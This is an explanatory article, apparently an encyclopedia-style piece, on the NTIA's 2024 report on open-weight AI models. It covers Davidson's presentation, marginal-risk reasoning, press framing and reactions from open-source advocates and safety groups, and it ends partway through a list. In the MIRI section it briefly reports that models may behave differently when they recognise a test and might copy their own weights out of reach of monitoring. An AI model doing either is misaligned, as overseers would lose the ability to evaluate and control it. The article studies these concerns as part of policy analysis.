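# Alan Davidson's presentation of the 2024 US government report on open-weight AI models

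## What was the report, and how did Davidson present it?

On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to President Joe Biden on powerful AI models that anyone can download. AI companies and researchers disagreed about whether the US government should let developers give such models away. NTIA advised against restrictions for now and asked the government to watch for risks that might justify them later. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, presented these conclusions to the press.

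NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its work concerns broadband access and the radio spectrum. Davidson became its head in January 2022, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Davidson to Step Down from NTIA on Jan. 20* (2024), and left in January 2025. His official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Alan Davidson*, describes 25 years of work on internet policy. He was associate director of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. He also started Google's public policy office in Washington, directed the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, and served in the Commerce Department under President Obama. He came to NTIA from Mozilla, the nonprofit that promotes an open internet. CDT later hosted the launch of NTIA's consultation on open-weight models, and the Open Technology Institute welcomed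 the report on the day it came out, in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

### Model weights and why nobody can recall them

An AI model calculates an output from an input, such as a typed question, using a very long series of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the model on large numbers of examples. Some keep the weights to themselves, so outsiders can use these closed models only through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models by posting the weights for download. By 2024, Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI had all released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models.

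Once the weights are released, users can fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. This takes far less money and expertise than building a model from scratch. A research group can use fine-tuning to adapt the model to a neglected language, but someone else can use it to remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. Users can also run the model on their own machines. That keeps their data private, which matters in health care and finance, but it also prevents the developer from seeing what they are doing. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer can still screen what users send to those models.

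The developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but anyone who already has them can keep sharing them. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove the files. A company that discovers a danger in its closed model can cut off access the same day. The decision to publish an open-weight model is the last real point of control, so any restriction works best before a model is released.

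People often call these models "open source", which is not quite right. Open-source software comes with code that anyone may examine, run, change and redistribute. At the December 2023 event transcribed in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2023), Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, said that an AI model would be open source in the traditional sense only if its training code and training data were released along with its weights, under a licence with no limits on use. Elizabeth Seger, an AI governance researcher, added that releasing the weights alone makes many of the feared harms possible, while many of the benefits require the other parts as well.

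### What Biden asked for

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public, report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and recommend policy. The order has its own definition of these models, which differs from the usual official sense of "dual-use" as technology with both civil and military applications. Under the order, a dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (which include its weights), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks,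 and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against such uses.

Few models met that description at the time, according to Travis Hall, the NTIA official who oversaw the work. He said this in March 2024 at an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (transcript, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, 2024). The report was therefore more about the most advanced models and what might come next than about the many smaller models people were already downloading.

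NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 21 February 2024 and gave the public five weeks to reply. It asked how long it takes for an open-weight model to match the ability of a new closed model, and whether there is any way to regain control of weights that have already spread. It also asked whether "widely available" means ten thousand recipients, a million, or open publication, and what the history of open-source software can teach. NTIA's outreach included two public events, and it received 332 comments, compared with more than 1,400 for an earlier request on holding AI systems accountable.

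### What Davidson said during the consultation

Davidson at first declined to take a side. "We're not trying to prejudge it one way or the other," he said in Axios' *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (13 December 2023), published the day of the CDT launch. He said he was glad that Biden had asked for a study instead of endorsing or rejecting openness. He also said he was focusing mainly on present harms involving bias, security and trust, and less on the risk of AI destroying humanity, though he thought that work on present harms might help reduce that risk.

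At CDT the same day, Davidson (2023) questioned the term "open source" in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*. He mentioned weights that developers had "open-sourced" and pointed out his own air quotes. He said that what people call open source in AI is very different from open-source software, and that part of the "collective homework" was to make the discussion more precise. He then repeated a line he had heard from a prominent venture capitalist: "You don't open source the Manhattan Project." Davidson said this might be extreme, but he agreed that there were clear concerns about releasing the most advanced models with no safeguard against misuse. He also worried that a handful of companies would control the most important models, and said that closed systems have historically tended to hold back experimentation. "This does not need to be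 an either-or debate," he concluded. According to the event's rough captions, he added that closed systems can undermine security too, a point missing from the prepared text.

He was a little more specific by February. In State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Alan Davidson* (2024), an interview at an internet policy conference, he called alarm about safety "an initial reaction" to the idea of opening up powerful models, and described the case for competition and wider access as a "competing view". He said the main finding so far was that the government faced "a gradient of openness" rather than a binary choice, with many possible decisions about how open a model should be. He expected the way forward to lie somewhere along that gradient. For example, a developer can give weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages so that there is time for problems to emerge.

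The gradient came up again at CSIS on 21 March, but *National Security and Open Weight Models* (Davidson, 2024) focused mainly on marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. If a search engine already turns up the same dangerous instructions, releasing a model that can recite them adds little risk. Anyone who wants restrictions therefore has to show that an open-weight model lets people do more harm than they could without it, which is harder than showing that the model can do harm.

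Davidson asked the CSIS panel to consider both how foreign adversaries might use open-weight models and how such models might serve American security. Gregory Allen, who moderated, noted that the United States had stopped selling China the advanced chips used to train large models. He raised the possibility that free weights might undermine those export controls by giving China models it would otherwise need the chips to train, but he left the question open.

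### What Davidson and NTIA said on 30 July 2024

In a short, even-toned formal statement, Davidson said that NTIA's report "recognizes the importance of open AI systems" and calls for closer monitoring of the risks of releasing the largest models' weights. He added that government should support AI development while building the capacity to understand and address new risks.

Davidson's statement appears in a press release titled "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" (NTIA, 2024). The title doesn't mention monitoring, but the first sentence of the release does, after the words "embracing openness". The accompanying fact sheet is titled "NTIA AI Report Calls for Monitoring, But Not Mandating Restrictions of Open AI Models" (NTIA, 2024), which gives a rather different impression of the report. Yet the fact sheet opens by describing the recommendations as "in support of making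 the key components of powerful AI models widely available". Both documents later mention possible future restrictions.

Reporters mostly emphasized the report's support for open-weight models. O'Brien (2024) wrote in the Associated Press story *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* that the White House was "coming out in favor" of the technology. Davidson told O'Brien that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk" and long-term worries about AI systems becoming too powerful. He said the administration still had safety concerns, but that the report reflected "a more balanced view" in which openness had real benefits.

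Davidson was more likely using "narrative" to mean the wider debate, which had included talk of the Manhattan Project, than admitting that he had changed his mind. In December he had already told Axios that existential risk was not his main focus, and he had listed the benefits of openness at CDT the same day.

Davidson explained more of his reasoning in the second interview that day, Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024). He said that some people thought the risks very high, but that the government had no precise way yet to tell how much risk openness adds. He said this was why NTIA had settled on a "monitor, but not mandate" approach. In March he had said that officials needed to measure the difference openness makes, and in July he gave their inability to do so as the reason for holding off. That is a defensible reason for not restricting anything yet, but it is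 an argument from ignorance. It does not show that the marginal risk is low, and Davidson did not claim that it was. He also left room for mandates later, saying, "It may ultimately be that we need to have requirements in place."

He also relied more on the comparison with software. In December he had cited open-source software as an earlier technology that raised fears about safety and misuse. Now he argued that opening up software had come to look safer, since many people could inspect the code and help find bugs, and he saw "an analog here" for AI. Seger had questioned this comparison at the CDT event. She thought it was a good one in general, but warned that flaws in an AI model might be as easy to find and exploit as flaws in software and much harder to repair. A software patch also works because the people running the program want it fixed, whereas someone who wants a model for a cyberattack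 will keep the old copy. Axios condensed the interview, and the published version has no answer from Davidson on either point.

Davidson's basic position changed little between December and July. He presented openness as both valuable and risky, and he refused to treat the choice as all or nothing. His emphasis did shift. At CDT he had discussed the fears before the benefits, but in July he put the benefits first. He also dropped the air quotes and spoke freely of "open systems", the kind of loose phrase he had asked people to make more precise.

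Davidson's compromise also changed. In the winter he had looked for a middle path in degrees of openness. NTIA kept a background section on this gradient in the report, but Davidson did not mention it in his press statement or in either published interview from July. He now described a middle path based on timing, in which the government would leave developers free to release weights today, collect evidence, and act later if the evidence called for it. Because nobody can recall released weights, this is riskier than a staged release would be. It works only if evidence of the danger appears before a dangerous model is released.

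Davidson summed up the report again on 7 January 2025, shortly before he left office, in *Technology in Service of Human Progress* (Davidson, 2025). He wrote that it "supports making the key components of these powerful AI models widely available" and, in the same sentence, that it calls for active government monitoring. NTIA's headline had also used "supports", but his own statement in July had used "recognizes", which is a weaker commitment because an official can recognise the importance of something and still restrict it. He also said that open weights would need a lot of work in the years to come. He has since become head of government affairs at Databricks, a data and AI company, which lists him as the moderator of a 2026 session on the clash between federal AI deregulation and new state laws.

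## What does the report recommend, and does the framing match it?

NTIA advised monitoring open-weight models and keeping the option to restrict them later, and Davidson summarised this advice fairly accurately. But the press release's phrase "embracing openness" is more favourable to openness than the analysis behind it, because NTIA could not tell whether the benefits of releasing weights outweigh the risks. Many news stories then omitted this uncertainty.

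### When a risk counts as marginal

NTIA judged open-weight models by marginal risk, the measure Davidson had put to the CSIS panel in March. A risk had to meet three conditions to count, and benefits had to meet the same ones:

1. It differs in size between open-weight and closed models.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to be dual-use foundation models.
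3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that developers have already released. This matters mainly for restrictions on weights, which do little about copies people already have.

Suppose a company plans to release a large model that writes convincing phishing emails. Under these conditions, the emails would not count as a marginal risk if closed models could write them just as easily, or if a small model or last year's open-weight models could write them too. NTIA wanted to avoid treating open-weight models more harshly than other technology with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

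Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had published a similar method in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps for assessing each kind of misuse, including describing the risks and defences that exist without open-weight models and asking how easily society could defend against the risks the models add. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also warned that their method could not weigh benefits against risks or identify dangers nobody had thought of.

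Their own preliminary analysis of two kinds of misuse found low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, as of early 2024, and considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images are among the best-documented harms from open weights, but people make them with models well under 10 billion parameters. Those models are too small to meet NTIA's second condition, which put the images at the edge of its remit. NTIA discussed them anyway and acknowledged the size limit as a weakness.

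Comparing each model with earlier releases can also hide cumulative risk. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release adds much marginal risk, but the series may add a great deal.

Marginal risk has since become the usual standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, described a "high-level consensus" behind it. The standard has been harder to apply, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

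NTIA had little to measure in 2024. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find online, though future models might. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. Among the benefits, it expected open weights to help start-ups that build products on existing models. It was less hopeful that they would affect competition among the few companies training the most advanced models. Davidson had worried about that concentration of control in December. NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast to say whether the risks outweighed the benefits, overall or in any one area.

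Most research also examines models that developers have already released. NTIA admitted that unless monitoring improved, evidence justifying a restriction "might arise only after" models with the dangerous ability, closed or open, had come out.

### The three options

NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

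Restrictions could include a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, licences, or compulsory staged release. Limits on models trained with biological data might make it harder to develop biological weapons, and limits on the most advanced models might prevent rival countries from using them to advance faster. But NTIA thought restrictions would make AI less transparent, slow research on safety and bias, and perhaps push investment and talent abroad. They would also achieve little if other countries kept releasing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as some courts have found for software code. Narrow restrictions might have fewer of these drawbacks than broad ones.

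Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and develop tests, and let it target its response at particular dangers while the public kept the benefits of open weights. It would also be expensive. Companies would have to supply information, which could burden small firms and expose trade secrets. Meanwhile, the risks of leaving weights unrestricted would remain, and NTIA warned that a badly run programme could spend a lot of public money without reducing those risks much.

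The government could accept openness by leaving developers alone, or promote it through subsidies, favourable procurement rules or other support. This option would put the lightest regulatory burden on developers, and it might also help small businesses and shift some AI research back to universities. But NTIA saw "several significant drawbacks". The government would find it harder to understand the risks or prepare for them, and incentives for openness "may well exacerbate" many of those risks. A model that created new biological or cyber threats could reach anyone from a foreign state to an amateur.

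NTIA recommended monitoring. It argued that the evidence did not justify restrictions, and that banning releases now would cut off some of the research needed to gather better evidence. The second argument is reasonable while the models are fairly harmless, but it gets weaker as they become more capable, because the evidence that settles the question may come from a release that causes harm.

NTIA also drew on the other two options by proposing subsidies and research funding for open-weight models and leaving open the possibility of restricting them later.

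### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

The first of the plan's three steps is to collect evidence. The government would standardise the testing and auditing of AI models, do its own research and fund outside researchers. It would also compel audits and disclosures "if appropriate". NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the authority.

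The most capable closed models were ahead of open-weight ones, and NTIA expected similar abilities to reach open-weight models "within months or years", so tests of closed models could give early evidence of what open-weight models would be able to do. As a result, some of the plan's heaviest demands could fall on companies that release no weights, even though the report is about open-weight models. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, already planned to test leading models before and after their release.

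NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before developers release their weights. It wanted the results made public where possible, but did not say that a model would have to pass.

Officials would keep a list of indicators, thresholds and possible responses for each risk, including unlikely ones. The indicators could be technical, such as AI agents' ability to manipulate their surroundings, or social, such as how many people use a system.

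To evaluate the evidence, the government would track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in closed models and its appearing in open-weight ones. There is no runway if the capability appears in an open-weight model first. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to automate a serious kind of cyberattack in January and an open-weight model matches it in October. Officials have nine months to notice the ability, judge the danger and put a response in place. If the tests take four months and new legal powers take a year, the runway is too short.

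Officials would also need a better way to decide which models to watch. The executive order's definition relies partly on the number of parameters, but NTIA noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA suggested considering nine other factors, including training data, computing power, tested abilities and number of users.

The government would consider acting once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It could require a licence before release, allow the public to use a model only through a hosted service, or block access to the model altogether. The authority might come from existing export law or from Congress, but NTIA did not examine the legal question in detail. It said that restrictions would need "significant evidence of risk" and that their success would depend heavily on other countries.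 Measures further downstream, such as better email filters or controls on physical materials, might often work better.

Anyone who wants a restriction would therefore have to show that the risks substantially outweigh the benefits, a comparison NTIA had just found it could not make. The plan's success thus depends on how much the evidence improves, and how soon.

### A worked example

An appendix applies the plan to the risk that AI will let more people make a weapon. Evaluators score two indicators: how much expertise a person needs when using the model, and how easily that person can get the materials. They then find the cell where the two scores meet. NTIA listed these responses for the government to consider:

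| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
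| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and closed-model access for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting what people can buy, and "fine-tuning" means imposing security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data.

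For example, suppose someone with a master's degree could use a model to make the weapon with materials from an unrestricted specialist supplier. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were already heavily regulated, the cell for that case is marked "nothing", so controls on materials can remove the case for restricting weights. But if a hobbyist could make the weapon even with heavily regulated materials, those controls are no longer enough, and the only response listed is to restrict models.

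In the table's 16 cells, restricting models appears 11 times and doing nothing appears three times. NTIA stressed that the table illustrates a process and does not propose actual thresholds, so the count is a poor guide to how often the government should intervene. Still, an agency that simply favoured openness would probably not have drawn up the table this way.

The table also does not isolate marginal risk. Its scores measure what a person can do with a model, open or closed, and do not subtract what the same person could do without it. NTIA left that comparison to the experts gathering the evidence. An absolute score would, however, catch a danger that built up through many small releases. The table omits benefits, though NTIA wanted officials to consider them when setting thresholds.

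### How well the framing fits the text

The friendly framing has support in the report. NTIA said the government should not restrict weights "at this time", and proposed research and subsidies to help open-weight models benefit the public. It also described its advice as continuing a long US tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology.

"Embracing openness" goes further than the report. NTIA supported developers' freedom to release weights for now, but it found the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also declined the option of simply accepting or promoting openness. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) called the press release "an explicit statement in favour of open-source", but pointed out that the report recognises both risks and benefits and asks the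 government to build capacity.

NTIA also wrote in the press release that its recommendations would help the government "quickly respond" to future risks. But in the report, NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively. A quick response depended on hiring people and developing tests that did not yet exist.

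NTIA's fact sheet lists research, indicators, thresholds and possible restrictions, but leaves out compelled audits and the lead time needed for policymaking. Readers could learn that the government might one day restrict weights without learning that it might first force companies, including those with closed models, to open their systems to auditors. This makes the plan look more voluntary than it was.

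The fact sheet also changes the scope of the main recommendation. In the report, NTIA advised against restricting dual-use foundation models in general at that time, but in the fact sheet it advised only against restricting weights for "currently available systems". Read literally, the fact sheet's advice doesn't cover a model due out the following week. The wording was probably just loose, but the difference matters because restrictions work best on models that developers have not yet released.

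### How the press reported it

Many reporters followed the press release. RFID Journal's *U.S. Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation* (2024) reused NTIA's headline with "NTIA" changed to "U.S.". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, kept the phrase "embracing openness" but also reported the call for monitoring.

O'Brien was wrong to attribute NTIA's position to the White House, because the report was advice that did not bind the President. The mistake is understandable, since Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke for the "Biden-Harris Administration" in NTIA's press release. The Decoder's headline, *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*, correctly presented the report as advice. But the article began by reporting that the government should not "regulate or restrict" releases, without mentioning compelled audits.

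Other outlets reported a verdict that NTIA had not reached. DailyAI reported in *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models* (2024) that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that NTIA took a "cautious yet optimistic view" that they would. NTIA had used "cautious yet optimistic" to describe its policy path, and had expressly declined to say whether the benefits or the risks were greater. Gilbert + Tobin later quoted the finding correctly and named monitoring as the chosen option, which contradicts the opening of its article.

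Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* said NTIA had found that weights "should be publicly available". That presents a decision not to forbid publishing weights as a recommendation to publish them. NTIA never said that companies with closed models ought to publish their weights. Further down, the article did describe the monitoring programme and the possibility of "outright restricting access" to a model. Information Age's *US govt argues in favour of open source AI* had a similarly one-sided headline, but its first paragraph mentioned that restrictions might become necessary.

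A subtler error was to report only half of the main finding. O'Brien quoted NTIA as finding that "current evidence is not sufficient" to warrant restrictions, but left out that the evidence was also insufficient to rule out future restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024) did the same. Both articles mentioned continued monitoring, so readers knew the matter was not closed. But the half they reported sounds like a finding in favour of open-weight models, when the full finding was that NTIA did not know enough to decide either way.

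At least two outlets put monitoring in their headlines, CDO Magazine with *NTIA Urges US Govt to Actively Monitor AI Model Risks* (2024) and FedScoop with *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*. FedScoop, which had received the report before publication and quoted from it at length, called it "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions were needed. Its article quoted both halves of the finding and mentioned compelled audits.

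## How did open-source advocates and safety proponents respond?

Supporters of open-weight models immediately welcomed the report. Safety groups had made their case to NTIA during the consultation four months earlier, and published very little about the finished report. In news coverage, MeriTalk quoted two supporters and no critics. O'Brien quoted no safety group and presented the dispute as one between companies, with OpenAI arguing for closed models and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg for a more open approach.

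### What supporters praised

Some supporters mainly liked the absence of restrictions. Kevin Bankston of CDT told MeriTalk that NTIA had "correctly concluded that there is not yet enough evidence of novel risks" to justify limits on distributing open models. He added that the evidence of benefits was "much clearer", a comparison NTIA itself had not made. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, quoted the monitoring recommendation in full and called it "forward-thinking". But the rest of its statement was about innovation, small businesses and the achievements of open models, including IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama.

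Others gave more weight to the monitoring. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, wrote that many of the "purported justifications" for restricting weights lacked concrete evidence. He also welcomed the plan to expand the government's capacity, because he thought rules for a fast-changing technology had to be flexible. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute praised the focus on marginal risk. He called collecting evidence and recognizing benefits the right starting point for policy on foundation models in general.

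Mozilla, Davidson's former employer, supported NTIA's plans for outside research, transparency and government expertise, but wanted more. Its *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* quoted both halves of NTIA's main finding, which many reporters had not done. It also asked for money to build and maintain open-source AI, help for developers in agreeing on responsible ways to release models, and a role for the agencies that protect civil rights and competition. Jenn Taylor Hodges, Mozilla's head of US public policy, told MeriTalk that federal resources could make open-source AI "a true counterweight to Big Tech". Mozilla agreed with NTIA that open weights alone would not bring lasting competition.

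The fullest defence of monitoring came seven weeks later from Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who called the policy "more than 'wait and see'" in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024). He argued that nobody yet knew what unique harms open models might cause or which rules would prevent them, so the government should hire the people and build the systems needed to find out, "and soon". This is a fair description of what NTIA recommended, but the work is expensive, and without funding the government would simply be waiting.

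Venzke also said that open models should not get a "free pass". He wanted testing and auditing requirements, privacy legislation, and bans on uses whose harms could not be mitigated. By contrast, the statements from Mozilla, Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute and the AI Alliance did not mention the audits that NTIA was prepared to compel.

### The safety case from March 2024

NTIA received the main safety arguments before it wrote the report. The strictest came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risks of AI more capable than people. MIRI (2024) thought the AI systems of the time were probably not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones, that developers should release weights only if they could be confident that this would not cause significant harm.

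MIRI bases its argument on how hard it is to know what a model can do. Nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and tests afterwards could not rule an ability out. Users keep getting more out of finished models through better prompts, fine-tuning, or software that lets the model carry out longer tasks. A model that passes every test at release may therefore turn out to be dangerous a year later. If its weights are public by then, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

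MIRI did think that a developer could gain some confidence that a model would not enable misuse. Testers would use every enhancement they could to try to get the model's help with a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon. If the model gave no meaningful help, and the testers had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities, it might be safe to release.

Tests for harm that a model might do on its own are less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. MIRI cited Anthropic's newly released Claude 3 Opus as an early example of a model recognising a test. MIRI also worried that future models could copy their own weights to a place where nobody could monitor them. A large developer might learn to prevent this, but a small company running downloaded weights might not take the same precautions.

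MIRI acknowledged that restricting weights has drawbacks, since outside researchers use open weights to study how models work and how to make them safer. It saw this as a reason to make current models more open. For more powerful models, it suggested that the government fund controlled access, which would let researchers examine a model's internals without spreading copies of it.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made two main recommendations in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). It wanted better ways to monitor AI and forecast when highly capable systems might arrive, which is close to what NTIA later proposed. It also wanted the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, which NTIA declined to recommend for the time being.

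A third comment came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) listed benefits of open weights: researchers can examine a model closely, companies can adapt it, and customers don't lose access when a provider has an outage or retires a product. He noted that these benefits are limited because users without the training data remain at a disadvantage and the largest models won't run on consumer hardware.

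Withers was pessimistic about safeguards because safety training mostly teaches a model not to use a dangerous ability without removing it, so users who have the weights can get the model to use it again. He thought America's rivals might gain more from open weights than America did, because the country that is behind learns more from copying. But he did not favour closing all models, because rivals that came to rely on American ones might invest less in their own. He suggested that the United States might encourage the spread of models about as good as China's, or slightly better, and discourage the release of its most advanced ones.

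Like Seger, he questioned comparing open-weight models to open-source software, a comparison Davidson later relied on. He added that nobody can read a neural network's weights the way programmers read code, so publishing weights does less to help people find flaws than publishing code does.

### A proposal for small delays

Some people from both camps agreed on a recommendation. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024) has 23 signatories. They include Dan Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, who are both prominent for warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and Nathan Lambert and Irene Solaiman, who both worked for organisations that publish or host open models. Rishi Bommasani, co-author of the February paper on marginal risk, also signed. All signed in a personal capacity.

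They proposed "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests before a release, in proportion to its risk. They preferred this to wholesale restrictions and wanted policy to strongly favour access. A developer might first let outside testers use a model through a controlled service, give them the information they need to examine it, and publish the weights later if they found nothing alarming. The group also proposed a shared database of flaws, like the one security researchers keep for software, so that developers would learn of problems found in models similar to their own.

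Under NTIA's plan, a developer can release the weights unless the government has already gathered enough evidence to intervene. Precautionary friction instead requires the developer to pause and test even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The pause allows time to find evidence while the developer can still act on it. The signatories admitted that staged access could be slow, and that questions about cost, privacy and legal liability remained open. They suggested starting with voluntary trials.

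NTIA counted mandatory staged release as a restriction and did not separately assess whether a short delay would have the same drawbacks as a ban. That is a pity, because most of those drawbacks would presumably be much smaller for a delay of a few weeks.

### The quiet after publication

MIRI and the Center for AI Policy do not appear to have published a response to the finished report, and reactions from other safety groups are hard to find. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology only summarised the report in a newsletter. The center described NTIA as recommending support for open models, the same simplification many reporters had made.

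Safety groups were probably quiet in part because a more urgent fight was under way in California. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) records that the state legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, at the end of August. The bill would have placed legal duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, including open-weight ones, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. NTIA's report was only advice and changed nothing immediately. The lack of criticism is therefore weak evidence that safety groups were content with the report.

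### Who has to prove what

Neither NTIA nor MIRI thought that existing models posed a catastrophic risk, and both said that nobody had a rigorous way to weigh the risks and benefits of releasing weights. But they disagreed about who should have to prove their case, so NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict releases yet, while MIRI concluded that developers should not release powerful models yet.

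NTIA put the burden on the government but was inconsistent about how heavy it should be. In one place it required that the risks "substantially outweigh" the benefits, and in another that they "sufficiently outweigh" them, which is a looser standard that does not specify the margin.

Many of the companies and trade groups that commented in March wanted the burden of proof to fall on those seeking restrictions, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted any intervention to require solid evidence. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models, called restrictions costly and not very useful. Databricks, which Davidson later joined, argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks and that the weights of even the most advanced models should be open.

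The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned against claims of risk made by AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. Senator JD Vance, by then Donald Trump's running mate, had made a similar complaint about the heads of large technology companies. It is reasonable to suspect this of a company that sells access to closed models, but the suspicion doesn't apply to MIRI, which sells none. Andreessen Horowitz also had its own financial interest as an investor in AI companies.

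A more serious problem with MIRI's standard is that it could become an indefinite ban. If tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities, a developer may never be confident enough to release a powerful model. MIRI justified the standard by arguing that developers have no right to impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them. That is a good reason to ask for more than an absence of proven harm, but it does not settle how much confidence is enough.

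Garcia said that concrete evidence was lacking, and he was right about the models of 2024. MIRI would largely have agreed. The safety proponents' argument was about later models, which nobody could test yet.

Mozilla argued in its March comment that "ill-considered solutions may cause irreparable damage" to open-source AI. So both sides were warning about irreversible mistakes. A bad law is easier to reverse, since Congress can repeal it and nobody can recall released weights, but a repeal would not necessarily bring back the researchers and companies that had left in the meantime.

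### Whether evidence can arrive in time

NTIA hoped that tests of the best closed models would give early warning of dangerous open-weight ones, but admitted that the evidence might come only after a release. The warning is more useful if open-weight models are far behind closed ones. MIRI estimated a gap of roughly two years, because Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, seemed about as capable as GPT-3.5, which MIRI dated to March 2022. Withers expected the gap to widen because the cost of training a leading model was on course to pass $1 billion within a few years, companies had stopped publishing their methods, and good training data was running short. But MIRI pointed out that better hardware and algorithms would let more and more developers match any given closed model. Together, these predictions suggest that officials would have more time to prepare, but that open-weight models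 would still eventually gain the dangerous abilities.

Better algorithms also make it harder to decide which models to watch. According to MIRI, the computing power needed to train an equally capable model was halving about every eight months. The executive order's reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations. At MIRI's rate, a model that just reached that threshold could be matched two years later by one trained with about an eighth as many operations, which would not have to be reported. MIRI wanted regulators to be able to lower such thresholds quickly and to base them on forecasts. The Working Group added that computing power was a poor measure of some dangers. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2 took far less computing power to train than many large language models but still carried risks.

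Using tests of closed models as an early warning can also underestimate the danger of open-weight models. The tests show what the testers managed to get out of a closed model, but users can fine-tune an open-weight model on data the testers never had. Withers gave the example of a foreign government with its own collection of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. An open-weight model fine-tuned on that collection might be better at cyberattacks than the closed model meant to give warning of it. NTIA recognised that training on confidential data could make future models more dangerous, but tests of closed models would not necessarily reveal that danger.

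The plan also depends on companies sharing information. When Axios asked whether monitoring would rely on the executive order's reporting requirements, Davidson said the report itself imposed none. He expected much of the information to come from the AI Safety Institute and hoped for more voluntary sharing. MIRI wanted authorities with the power to audit developers, which NTIA had recommended using only where appropriate.

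NTIA and the advocates had other answers to the irreversibility argument, of uneven strength:

- **Instructions are not enough to make a weapon.** NTIA noted that a person also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. This is a good reply about biological and chemical weapons, but a weaker one about cyberattacks, where the model may be able to write and run the attack itself.
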